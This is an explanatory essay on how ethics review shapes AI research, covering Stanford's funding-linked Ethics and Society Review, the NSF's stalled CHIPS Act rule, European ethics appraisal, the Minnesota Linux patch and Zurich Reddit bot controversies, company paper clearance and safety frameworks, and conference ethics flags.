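*Supporting Societal Impact Ideation through LLM-Powered System Design* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, presents three tools that use language models. BLIP supplies real cases of technology having unwanted consequences. PeaceBot simulates people with different stakes in a project. Hippo displays a model's intermediate reasoning so users can correct its assumptions before accepting its answer. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) favour using AI agents for breadth and experts for judgement.

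The researchers in the interviews lacked examples and other people's viewpoints, and these tools can use a language model to produce plenty of both. But a team with forty possible harms on its list still has to decide which ones deserve time and money. Someone could test whether guidance helps with that by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of projects and later comparing the safeguards the two halves put in place.

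### The same risk, seen early and late

In one project at Stanford, recognising a risk did lead to action. Stanford HAI describes researchers who wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. To receive their grant, they had to describe how the project might harm society, on a form that included examples of risks and safeguards. The examples helped them realise that someone could misuse their tool to find and develop toxic chemicals.

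The researchers first planned only to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The reviewers encouraged them to go further, because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily went back to the reviewers for more help, which prompted the reviewers to develop a framework that other teams could also use to reduce the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

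In *Dual use of artificial intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described a similar risk, which they recognised only after building their tool. By then they had fewer choices than the Stanford team.

| Choice | Stanford team, with a proposal | Urbina and colleagues, with a working tool |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build it | Open | Already made |
| What it does and what data it learns from | Open, for the price of a new plan | Open only by rebuilding it |
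| Who can use it | Open, with time to budget for checks and monitoring | Open for as long as the team controls every copy |
| How much to publish | Open | Open |
| Whom to consult | Anyone, before making commitments | Anyone, but about a tool that already exists |

By the time Urbina and colleagues recognised the risk, they could no longer redesign the tool easily or choose not to create it. They could still control access to it and decide what to publish, and they warned other researchers in their article.

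Carefully controlling access to the tool at either stage could prevent much of its misuse. But neither team could do much to stop other chemists from working out for themselves that such tools can find harmful chemicals.

The Stanford team also had time to look for advice. When it found that nobody had good enough guidance, it could ask for some before it finished the tool. A team close to release would have been under more pressure to settle for whatever guidance existed.

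The two tools differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the value of acting early. Stanford HAI also chose the example to illustrate its own programme, and does not report whether the safeguards prevented any misuse. The outcome depended on researchers who sought more advice than they had been asked to get. A less willing team might have responded to the reviewers only by adding a paragraph to the form.

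### Guidance as a hazard

The examples that alerted the Stanford team could also give ideas to someone who wanted to do harm. A public list of dangerous capabilities shows such a person which ones experts fear most, and a precedent that explains why a team withheld its model shows them a model worth copying. Making a registry anonymous does not solve this, because it hides who the researchers are but still reveals what is dangerous about their work.

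A list of categories could help a would-be attacker who lacks only a goal, but it would teach very little to one who lacks skills, materials or a working method. In biology, much of the general information is already public. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* bases its approach on what scientists and policymakers had already written about risky laboratory research. Repeating this at the same level of generality tells an attacker little, but it may be new to a computer scientist who has never read a biosecurity policy.

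The danger grows with the amount of detail, so guidance writers can publish the categories and restrict the particulars. Similarly, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of tests of how AI agents assess biosecurity risks, publishes two paired examples and restricts access to the full set of 107 tests. A registry could show publicly that a team had withheld part of a model because of a certain type of risk, and reserve the details for researchers with a legitimate need. A help desk can be even more discreet because it advises one team about one project and does not have to publish anything.

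Restricting guidance can keep the details from researchers with little support, who need them most. A student at a small university, for example, may not know anyone who can arrange access. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the advice is good. Much AI research, including the face project, does not need this secrecy. An employer who wants to sort applicants by personality can think of it without a university's guidance. Secrecy makes more sense in fields such as biology and computer security, where one specific detail could bring someone closer to causing serious harm.

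## Does review as a condition of funding change projects?

Checklists and help desks reach only the researchers who choose to use them. Since 2020, Stanford University has tried to reach the others through its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which requires AI teams to discuss their project's risks to society before they receive their grant money. The ESR covers grants from Stanford HAI, including the one for the toxicity predictor.

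### Why funding, and how the review works

The idea of tying review to grants began with an email in which Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, pointed out that IRBs dealt with risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, recalls in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that he kept thinking about her comment until he turned it into such a review.

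Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, tied review to funding because researchers often need money and usually ask for it before they have settled on their data, model and tests. Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, and conference rules take effect only when the work is finished. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021), Bernstein calls funding the "one point of leverage".

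The review has six steps:

1. Applicants attach a short statement, usually about a page, on the project's risks to society and what they will do about them.
2. HAI carries out its usual merit review and picks the proposals it wants to fund. Only these go to the ESR panel, whose members come from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one from a different one. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. Applicants never see the score.
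4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. Every team receives comments, but only some teams have to respond.
5. Those teams reply in writing or talk to the panel's chairs, sometimes more than once. The chairs handle these exchanges so that the first reviewers can stay anonymous to their colleagues.
6. The panel makes its recommendation and HAI releases the money.

Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, which contains the instructions for applicants, divides the discussion of each risk into three parts. The team with the face model might write that employers could use the model to sort job applicants (the risk), that researchers should control who uses tools that guess private traits (the principle), and that the team will keep the weights on its own servers (the commitment). The review's designers began to require safeguards because early applicants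 tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

Merit review comes first, so the panel spends no time on proposals that HAI would reject anyway. The disadvantage is that by then a team has already chosen its question, partners and budget.

### The first year

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams (29%) to respond to its comments at least once. It eventually supported all 41 proposals.

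A perfect pass rate could mean that the teams fixed their problems or that the panel was easy to satisfy. Bernstein and colleagues describe three cases, which give some support to each explanation. A team building AI tutors made two checkable commitments, to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test whether they worked for different groups of students.

The safeguards in the other two cases were weaker. One team was developing models for remote sensing, the collection of data about the Earth from a distance. It recognised that authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance, and promised to work only on sustainability. The panel commented that naming the danger would not by itself prevent it, but did not require a reply. Another team wanted to detect stress at work. After two rounds of comments, it agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper.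 Those explanations might influence other researchers, but they would do little to stop an employer who wanted to monitor staff.

Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, report that 58% of respondents to a survey afterwards said the ESR had influenced the design of their project. The 95% confidence interval is 37% to 77%, so the true share among similar researchers could be well under half or about three-quarters. They sent the survey only to the leaders of the 35 seed grants, and researchers from 23 projects answered. The published percentages fit 15 of 26 people reporting an influence, so a few projects probably supplied more than one answer.

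All the respondents were willing to go through the review again. This is limited evidence in the review's favor, because HAI had wanted to fund all their projects and the panel had supported them all. Of those the panel had not asked to respond, 37% said they would take part again only if they had to.

"Influenced" can also mean very little, so the interviews are more useful. Of 16 researchers from 15 projects, four could name something concrete they had changed. Two of these changes were significant, and one altered the project's main research question. Six others said it was too early to name a change but expected one. Five saw no effect. The last said the panel's comments, which came before the grant, could have changed the project if they had not concerned data the team had already collected.

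Sarah Billington, a professor of civil engineering, has described publicly how the review affected her work. Her team planned buildings that would sense how their occupants were feeling and respond. The panel worried that employers could use the sensors to watch their staff, a risk the team had not thoroughly considered. The team began looking at new ways to combine and anonymise the data, and expanded its research into what people would be comfortable sharing.

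The panel's written comments are better evidence than people's recollections. Panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned on 26 of the 35 seed proposals, including 18 of the 25 that they let through without a reply from the applicants. Most teams working alone had therefore missed a risk that a colleague from another department could see.

Panel members were much less likely to suggest what to do, and offered specific safeguards on only six proposals. One medical researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped the team judge how serious the problems were, or whether the benefits outweighed them. Another researcher, who had gone through several rounds, said the last one felt like "busy work". Bernstein and colleagues admit that panel members tended to behave like reviewers when they were supposed to be coaches.

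Some of the benefit may come before the panel reads anything. One engineer said the team had spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. If that is typical, having to write for a critical panel may do as much good as the panel's comments.

### Later figures

By November 2024, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals for over $67 million in research funding. Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of the projects, and only bias came up more often (80%). In the first year, applicants raised dual use in 10 of the 35 seed proposals and panel members raised it in 8, so it came up in at most 18 (51%). The increase may be because AI became easier to misuse, but Stanford had also started listing dual use as a common risk in its instructions,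 which would prompt more people to mention it.

A warning that applies to 61% of projects does little to identify the dangerous ones, and someone has to read every proposal. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or postdocs could screen the proposals first, roughly halving the number professors had to read.

The November 2024 totals appear to be the latest that Stanford has published, but the review continues. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which offers up to $75,000 each for about 25 projects, still requires the one-page statement and lists the panel's recommendation among its selection criteria. The Stanford Daily reports that the panel has also received requests to review projects outside the grant process, so some researchers evidently want the review even when their funding doesn't depend on it.

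The process has spread less than its founders hoped. In 2021 James Landay, then HAI's associate director, expected some version of it to become the norm in AI development. Stanford University (2023) reported that other Stanford programmes were exploring it and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. No other university appears to have adopted it.

### What a controlled trial would look like

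Nobody knows what these teams would have done without the review, because Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and did not record the researchers' attitudes or plans beforehand. A few researchers said they had applied partly because of the ESR, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. All the teams worked at one wealthy university, and nobody measured whether the changes prevented any harm. HAI keeps the final decision when a team and the panel cannot agree. The panel supported every project in the first year, so HAI did not have to decide whether to refuse funding on the panel's advice.

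A trial could deal with several of these problems by randomly assigning fundable proposals to three groups. The first group would receive its money as usual. The second would write a statement and receive the panel's comments, but would get the money regardless of how it responded. The third would have to satisfy the panel before getting the money. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the advice, and comparing the last two would measure the added effect of making funding conditional. If the condition added nothing, funders could offer the advice without it.

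The panel would read the original proposals from all three groups and list its concerns, but would keep the first group's list to itself. A year later, assessors who did not know which team was in which group would check how many of the listed concerns each team had dealt with. The first group's results would show how often teams solve a problem without help. The panel would still have to warn a team in that group about anything so dangerous that staying silent would be wrong.

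The trial would need far more projects than HAI funds in a year. Suppose that 20% of teams would add a concrete safeguard without help, and 40% would do so after review. Each group would need about 82 projects for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Two groups would need about as many proposals as Stanford reviewed in the ESR's first five years, and three would need about 246. If review raised the share only from 20% to 30%, each group would need nearly 300. Several universities or a large public funder would have to take part.

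Even a trial of this size would probably be too small to measure serious harm, which is rare and may take years to appear. But it could follow the projects to publication and count how often conference reviewers raised concerns about each group's papers. That would directly test Partnership on AI's prediction that dealing with risks early leaves little for publication venues to object to. The trial should also record the hours people spent, the delays and any projects that teams abandoned.

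### The National Science Foundation's unfinished rule

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across science and engineering, could easily supply that many projects, and Congress has already told it to collect much of the information. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act (U.S. Code, *Title 42*) gave NSF's director 24 months from 9 August 2022 to change the instructions for grant proposals so that applicants would have to include ethical and societal considerations where relevant. The director would take these into account when reviewing proposals.

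The requirement is looser than Stanford's. Applicants may describe foreseeable risks and ways to reduce them, or state that none are apparent. An applicant who has not looked hard could make that statement honestly, as most of the nanoscience researchers in the British trial might have done. The director also decides how much the answers should affect an award. But Congress told NSF to write clear guidance on what counts as a foreseeable risk and to encourage grant holders to update their answers each year.

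NSF published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* on 27 August 2024, after the deadline for the new instructions had passed. It contained seven questions for the public, with answers due by 13 December. NSF asked how to identify risks and include them in merit review, but did not commit to any particular change.

The Stanford group suggested that the statement NSF applicants already write about their work's benefits to society should also cover possible harm. To save time, it recommended adding one or two people to existing review panels instead of setting up a separate process. FASEB (2024), a federation of biological and medical research societies, wanted to keep ethics out of merit review and have agency staff check the proposals NSF had already prioritised for funding.

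FASEB's order is closer to what Stanford itself does. If the same reviewers judge a project's science and its risks together, a vague worry can lower the project's score by a few points and lose it the grant without anyone discussing how to address the worry. One engineer in the Stanford interviews feared this kind of combined score. Checking the risks later gives the team a chance to change the plan, but it takes more staff and can delay the award.

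By late 2026, NSF does not appear to have issued the instructions that Congress required. According to UMBC's *NSF Policy Notice*, it postponed the planned fiscal year 2026 edition of its proposal guide to match forthcoming changes to federal grant rules. In June 2026 it released a draft replacement, which NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes as including changes that the law requires. Comments closed on 24 August. NSF (2026) plans another 30-day comment period and hopes to bring in the final version by the middle of fiscal year 2027.

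The draft may not fill the gap either. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026), which summarises the main changes for FASEB's members, lists faster public access to papers, tighter research security and new wording on dangerous pathogen research, but no requirement to discuss risks to society. The summary may be incomplete, but a new requirement for applicants would be a strange thing to leave out. NSF has used a supplement to its current guide to carry out the same Act's restrictions on funding for universities with ties to Confucius Institutes. It could presumably have done the same for section 10343.

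Review would be difficult to scale. The University of California (2026) says its campuses alone submitted 2,742 proposals to NSF in fiscal year 2025 and received 994 awards. Reviewing only the funded projects would mean handling about six times as many in one year as Stanford's panel reviewed in its first five.

A national funder also has much more power over researchers than a university grant scheme. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can look for money elsewhere. This is reasonable for a $75,000 seed grant, but few American scientists could easily replace NSF funding. NSF's draft would have an undefined "leadership official" approve awards, and the University of California objects that this person might apply unpublished or changing priorities. An ethics check with vague criteria could be abused in the same way. The U.S.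 Code limits this power for federal health research. Once the required reviewers have recommended a project, the health secretary cannot withhold funding on ethical grounds without first convening an advisory board.

### Ethics appraisal in Europe

The European Union has shown that a large funder can routinely review proposals for ethical issues. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the process under the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. All applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and those who declared any had to explain them in an annex. After the scientific evaluation, every proposal in line for funding entered the ethics procedure.

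At the European Research Council, which funds researchers' own ideas, staff first looked at proposals that raised no immediate concerns and decided which needed a full screening. In the EU's fellowship and training programme, most proposals in line for funding went straight to screening. Two or more outside experts did the screening, and serious or complicated cases went on to a deeper assessment.

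An applicant who ticked no boxes could therefore still face questions, so the system depends less on self-assessment than section 10343 would. Sorting the proposals first also keeps the workload manageable, as Bernstein and colleagues hoped to do at Stanford. But an issue on a checklist can be as ordinary as a missing consent form, so counting the issues that experts add would not measure how often they persuade a team to build something safer.

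National funders use similar methods. Many Swedish agencies ask applicants which ethical issues their project raises, how they will handle them and why the expected benefits justify the work, according to Stockholm University's *Ethics requirements from funding agencies*. Under its *Framework for research ethics*, Britain's Economic and Social Research Council can also act after awarding a grant, and considers suspending payments or ending the grant if an ethics committee finds that the project needs major changes and can no longer have the committee's support. Such a funder could still step in if the face model unexpectedly turned out to be good at guessing who was ill, provided that somebody sent the project back to a committee.

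## How well does review inside companies and universities work?

Most universities have a committee that could review risky AI research, but most AI projects never reach it. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) checks that researchers have kept the risks to the people they study as low as a sound design allows. It also checks that the remaining risks are reasonable, given any benefit to those people and the importance of what the study may show.

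The federal rules for IRBs cover research about people. Bernstein and colleagues explain that boards such as Stanford's treat a study about an algorithm as outside their remit, however many people the algorithm may later affect. When a board does review a project, the rules also keep its members from including among the risks anything that might later result from people using the findings.

Under this restriction, a board can count what psychologists would learn from the face project as a benefit, but it cannot count what employers would do with that knowledge as a harm. There is a sensible reason for the restriction. A board that could weigh effects on public policy, which is the example the rules give, might block a study because it disliked the likely conclusion.

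Studies that could hurt people who are not their subjects are a harder case. *The protection of non subjects from research harm*, by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommends that IRBs look for risks to these bystanders and try to reduce them. It acknowledges the concern that IRBs take on too much, but does not accept this as a reason to ignore bystanders. Under this advice, a board could ask about pedestrians near a test of a self-driving car, but not about who might misuse the finished software.

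These committees should be much better at catching harm done during a study, since preventing it is their main job, but they have still missed cases of it.

### Flawed patches for Linux

Volunteers and company engineers maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. In August 2020, according to a timeline quoted by Cook (2021), researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches under false identities. Three of the patches contained deliberate flaws. The researchers, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, wanted to show that an attacker could add a weakness to open-source software by disguising it as a small repair.

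None of the three patches entered the Linux kernel. But maintainers had spent time on them, and nobody had asked the maintainers whether they wanted to take part in an experiment.

Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, say they did not apply to their institutional review board (IRB) at the start because they did not think their study was research on people. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, then accepted their paper with scores in the top 5% of submissions. One member of its programme committee briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up.

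The objections came from outside, after Lu posted the abstract on Twitter in November. A group of security professionals and academics wrote to the conference chairs that the study appeared to have experimented on people (*Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*). The chairs asked Wu and Lu to consult their IRB, which decided the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

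The IRB first considered the experiment about four months after the patches went out, too late to protect anyone. The following May, the IEEE S&P'21 Program Committee (2021) concluded that the IRB had not received enough detail. The committee also called its own chairs' request a mistake, because an IRB should decide before a study begins.

The conference looked again only because of another project by the same research group. In April 2021 Linux developers objected to new patches from the group, and the kernel community banned the whole university from contributing, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). Developers also began re-examining the group's older work. The researchers wrote in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that 190 unrelated patches were under review. The Linux Foundation's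 report on the incident thanked 85 developers for helping, according to a count by one reader of LWN's news item *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

This time the whole programme committee investigated. It found that the study did not follow the Menlo Report, the American guidelines for ethical research in computing. It also found that parts of the paper were misleading and that the experiments did not convincingly support its main claims. The chairs were planning a vote on retraction when the authors withdrew the paper. Wu and Lu (2021) wrote in their letter that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others copy it.

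Withdrawal could do those two things, and may have discouraged imitators, but it could not restore the time the maintainers had lost. The programme committee thought a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have been at least as informative and much less harmful. An adviser could have suggested that sort of change in an hour before the study began.

Wu and Lu later thought they should have approached the community's leaders first. Doing so need not have spoiled the experiment. Companies test their staff with fake phishing emails in much the same way, with a manager's approval but without telling the staff when to expect one. The Linux Foundation's advisory board recommended working with researchers to write a guide to good practice, so that the next team would know whom to ask.

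In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, the chairs of NAACL, a language-technology conference, similarly argue that ethical review should happen as far as possible before submission, ideally while researchers are designing the study. They also note that IRB approval can take months. That delay helps explain why a team might want to conclude that its work doesn't need IRB review.

### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

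Researchers at the University of Zurich went to a review committee before testing how well AI could change people's minds in ordinary online debate. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers didn't tell its users, its moderators or Reddit about the accounts.

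Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first read a user's posting history and guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows that the researchers falsely stated in their instructions to that model that the users had given informed consent.

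*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) cites a university spokeswoman as saying that a faculty ethics committee reviewed a project of four studies, including the Reddit experiment, in 2024. The committee warned that the Reddit study would be "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

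The committee's advice was good and came in time, but the researchers did not follow it. They did not have to, because the committee's assessments are only recommendations. They later said in their defense that the committee had approved the study and accepted that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. Both accounts could be true if the committee attached its advice to an approval.

Zurich's committee may have had so little power because of how Swiss law defines human research. According to University of Zurich guidance, studies of mental processes in healthy people generally fall outside the national law on human research. A persuasion experiment can therefore face less legal oversight than a study that takes saliva samples, even if it reaches millions of readers.

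It is also unclear how much the committee knew. Notebookcheck reports that the moderators accused the researchers of getting approval for arguments based on people's values and then switching to personalised ones without going back to the committee. If so, the committee, like the Minnesota IRB, had judged an incomplete description. Partnership on AI said in 2021 that how well an institution can apply its policies depends on how accurately researchers describe their work.

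Even a full description might not have been enough. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists what she would have checked as a committee member:

- whether the risks were no greater than those of daily life;
- whether any other method could answer the question;
- whether the knowledge was worth going without consent;
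- whether the researchers would tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers would ask a school before studying its pupils. But she admits she might not have foreseen a bot posing as a trauma therapist, which she thinks would probably have kept the study from being classed as low-risk.

The researchers were better placed to notice, since they say they read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some personal identity or experience. The team must have seen such claims many times and carried on. A committee that asked to see the first fifty comments could have stopped the experiment within days.

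The moderators found out after the experiment had ended but before the results were published. They asked the university to block publication, arguing that a published paper would encourage more experiments on people who had not agreed. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but replied that blocking publication was outside its remit. It added that suppression would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. The researchers decided not to publish after a public outcry and threats of legal action from Reddit.

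By then a draft was circulating, including the finding that the AI was three to six times as successful as humans at changing minds. Reddit also let the moderators release the bots' comments, which allowed Jaidka and Ahmed to study them. The researchers lost a publication, but the decision kept little of the study secret and did nothing to repair the harm to the forum's users.

### Could they have done it with consent?

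The Zurich team argued that experiments requiring consent cannot show how people behave when they don't know anyone is trying to persuade them. This argument is serious because, if it were right, a committee would have to choose between gaining that knowledge and protecting participants' rights.

Two studies from 2026 suggest there was more room than that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people held text conversations with either a human persuader or an AI. The participants had given informed consent but did not know whether their partner was human. An Oxford departmental committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute had both approved the work.

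*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) used a less artificial setting. Participants used a chatbot for eight weeks, and some didn't know that theirs was arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single openly persuasive conversation.

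This experiment also deceived its participants, so a committee would still have had difficult questions to ask. But it used people who had joined a study, rather than strangers in a forum that had banned such bots. It also tested a question close to the Zurich team's and showed that realistic conditions greatly weaken the effect. Zurich's committee had been right to ask for a better justification.

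The university has since promised stricter review and prior coordination with online communities, which would address the lack of permission. To keep researchers from ignoring advice, it would also need to make some of that advice binding, as Stanford does by holding back grant money.

### Review inside companies

Company researchers often have no IRB, but their employers can demand much more than a university can. Bernstein and colleagues were inspired by a programme that Microsoft Research set up in 2013. Its reviewers draw on anthropology and consider effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals, so they review many projects that an IRB would not. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make review a condition of whatever researchers need from them, such as permission to hire an intern.

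Google has used a project's subject to decide whether it needs review. In December 2020, Reuters reported that the company had introduced a review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The face project would therefore have required consultation at Google before it began.

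The choice of reviewers is less reassuring, because public-relations staff are there to protect the company's reputation, which an accurate paper can damage. Reuters also reported that in at least three cases Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

A dispute over one paper had become public earlier that month. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, criticised the race to build ever larger language models, which Google was also building. The paper covered the models' environmental costs, the biases they absorb from web text and how easily their fluent output misleads people. Google told Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and set conditions for staying. Google said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said the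 company had fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had given one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and had overlooked work on making models more efficient and less biased. Those complaints may have been fair, but missing references are a matter for peer reviewers, and authors can add them quickly. The demand to withdraw the paper was out of proportion to the stated fault, so many people assumed that Google really objected to its conclusions. Without a written decision that named the reviewers and their reasons, Google could not easily show otherwise. The paper still appeared at a conference in March 2021, and the dispute brought it far more readers.

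More recent disputes have been about competition and policy. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince more people before publishing. Current and former staff said the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economics team had left. One of them wrote to colleagues about a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous.

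These accounts rely heavily on unnamed or departing employees, who may be unusually dissatisfied, and a company is entitled to keep some trade secrets. But outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld a paper because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. A company that uses the same process for both kinds of paper also makes its safety decisions harder to believe.

### Checks on the model instead of the paper

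The companies with the most capable AI models have safety frameworks, which are published policies about dangerous capabilities. A typical framework names capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets levels of concern, and lists the safeguards the company should have at each level. Staff test models against those levels while there is still time to act.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, extends some reviews to large-scale use inside the company. Precautions during development and internal use matter because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. Someone might steal it, or employees might give it access to systems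 that it then misuses.

| | Clearance of a paper | Check under a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| What staff examine | A draft and its claims | A model's abilities and the safeguards around it |
| When | After the results are in | During development, before wide internal use or before release |
| What they can change | Wording, detail, timing, whether to publish | Further training, security, who may use the model and for what |
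| What they can miss | Harm from building or using the model | Harm from an idea that others can copy |

Even if a model passes every test in a framework, a paper about how the company trained it can help a less careful competitor. Frameworks also tend to focus on catastrophic risks from the largest models, so they would probably not cover the face model.

Company safety policies share a weakness with the clearance of papers, because in both cases the company writes the rules and can change them. Anthropic had committed not to train more capable models unless its safeguards were adequate. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a more flexible policy that relies more on published plans and risk reports. The company argued that if it alone stopped, it would leave the field to less careful developers. This may well be true, but every competitor can make the same argument.

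The law has begun to limit this freedom a little, though companies still choose most of the thresholds. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use and to publicly justify any material change within 30 days.

### When the reviewer works for the company

Unlike outsiders, internal reviewers can see failed experiments, question the engineers and test a model that hasn't been disclosed. They can also ask for a redesign. A conference reviewer who suspects that the Linux study was unnecessary can only say so, whereas a research director could have told the team to use a simulated project.

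However, the reviewers' employer gains or loses from what they decide. A company profits from releasing a product and suffers from criticism of it, so its reviewers will tend to be too lenient with risky launches and too strict with unwelcome findings. Universities are under similar but milder pressure, because they gain from papers and grants, and a scandal gives them a reason to describe the risks as minimal.

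Company review is predictably biased against papers that criticize the company's products, so records of its decisions can reveal the bias. Suppose a company delayed 30% of papers critical of its products and 10% of the others. The critical papers might have been weaker or more dangerous, but the company would have to explain the difference. To allow this comparison, reviewers would have to record each decision, the reason for it and the reason's category (safety, law, quality or commercial interest). The company could publish the totals without revealing the papers.

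Published criteria would help authors too. A team that knows in advance what counts as a safety objection can plan its research to avoid one, and can tell when a manager is using safety as a pretext. Gebru's request to know who had objected would have been routine under such a system.

Outside members could make internal review more independent, although a company that picks and pays them can choose agreeable ones. Fixed terms and a right to publish a dissent would make them harder to ignore. They would need access to unpublished work, which companies will resist most where competition is fiercest. One compromise is to involve them only in appeals, so that they see only a few disputed cases, under a confidentiality agreement. Appeals also need a deadline, because a long enough delay can prevent publication even if nobody rejects the paper.

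Appeals processes are usually for researchers whose work a reviewer has blocked. The Linux maintainers and the users of r/ChangeMyView needed a way to object to research that was going ahead, but neither group knew about it. When a study depends on its subjects not knowing about it, someone who represents them has to hear about the plan first and be able to refuse. The r/ChangeMyView moderators have said they would have declined if asked.

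## Does ethics review at AI conferences change the research?

Conference reviewers see much AI research that no ethics committee has looked at. Both university and company teams must go through their review to publish at NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) or the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). But by then the research is done. A team working with faces, for example, has already copied the portraits, trained its model and written its paper.

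### From impact statements to ethics flags

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer review should make researchers confront the possible harms of their work. NeurIPS tried something similar in 2020 with its impact statements. According to Prunkl and colleagues, reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, but the chairs sent it to a pool of ethics advisers only if its technical reviews were strong. Of more than 11,000 submissions, 13 reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed a problematic dataset. Unlike removing a dataset, revising a statement takes little time and need not change the research.

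In 2021 NeurIPS introduced ethics guidelines and a checklist for authors that covers social impact and matters such as reproducibility. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that ethics review that year led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection on ethical grounds. The other two conferences also let reviewers flag papers for ethics review.

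### How a flag reaches a decision

Suppose the face team submits its paper to ICML, and one reviewer is worried about the portraits. On the 2026 review form, ICML asks that reviewer to flag the paper, choose the expertise an ethics reviewer would need (here, privacy) and explain the concern. The flag goes to the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the paper's reviewers. The area chair can dismiss it, settle it with the reviewers and authors, or send it on for ethics review.

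Two ethics reviewers give advice, if possible while the authors can still reply. If the reviewers think the problem can't be fixed, an ethics chair adds a third opinion. The programme chairs, who run paper selection, make the final decision.

Many ethics flags go no further than the area chair. ICML tells area chairs that they can dismiss a flag on purely theoretical work if the only concern is that someone might one day misuse the theory. ICML's *Research Ethics* also excuses authors from fully covering speculative uses of general-purpose methods. This is reasonable, because nobody can foresee much about such methods, but it limits the review mostly to dangers that are visible in the application, as in the face project. A new way of training every kind of network might have no such visible danger.

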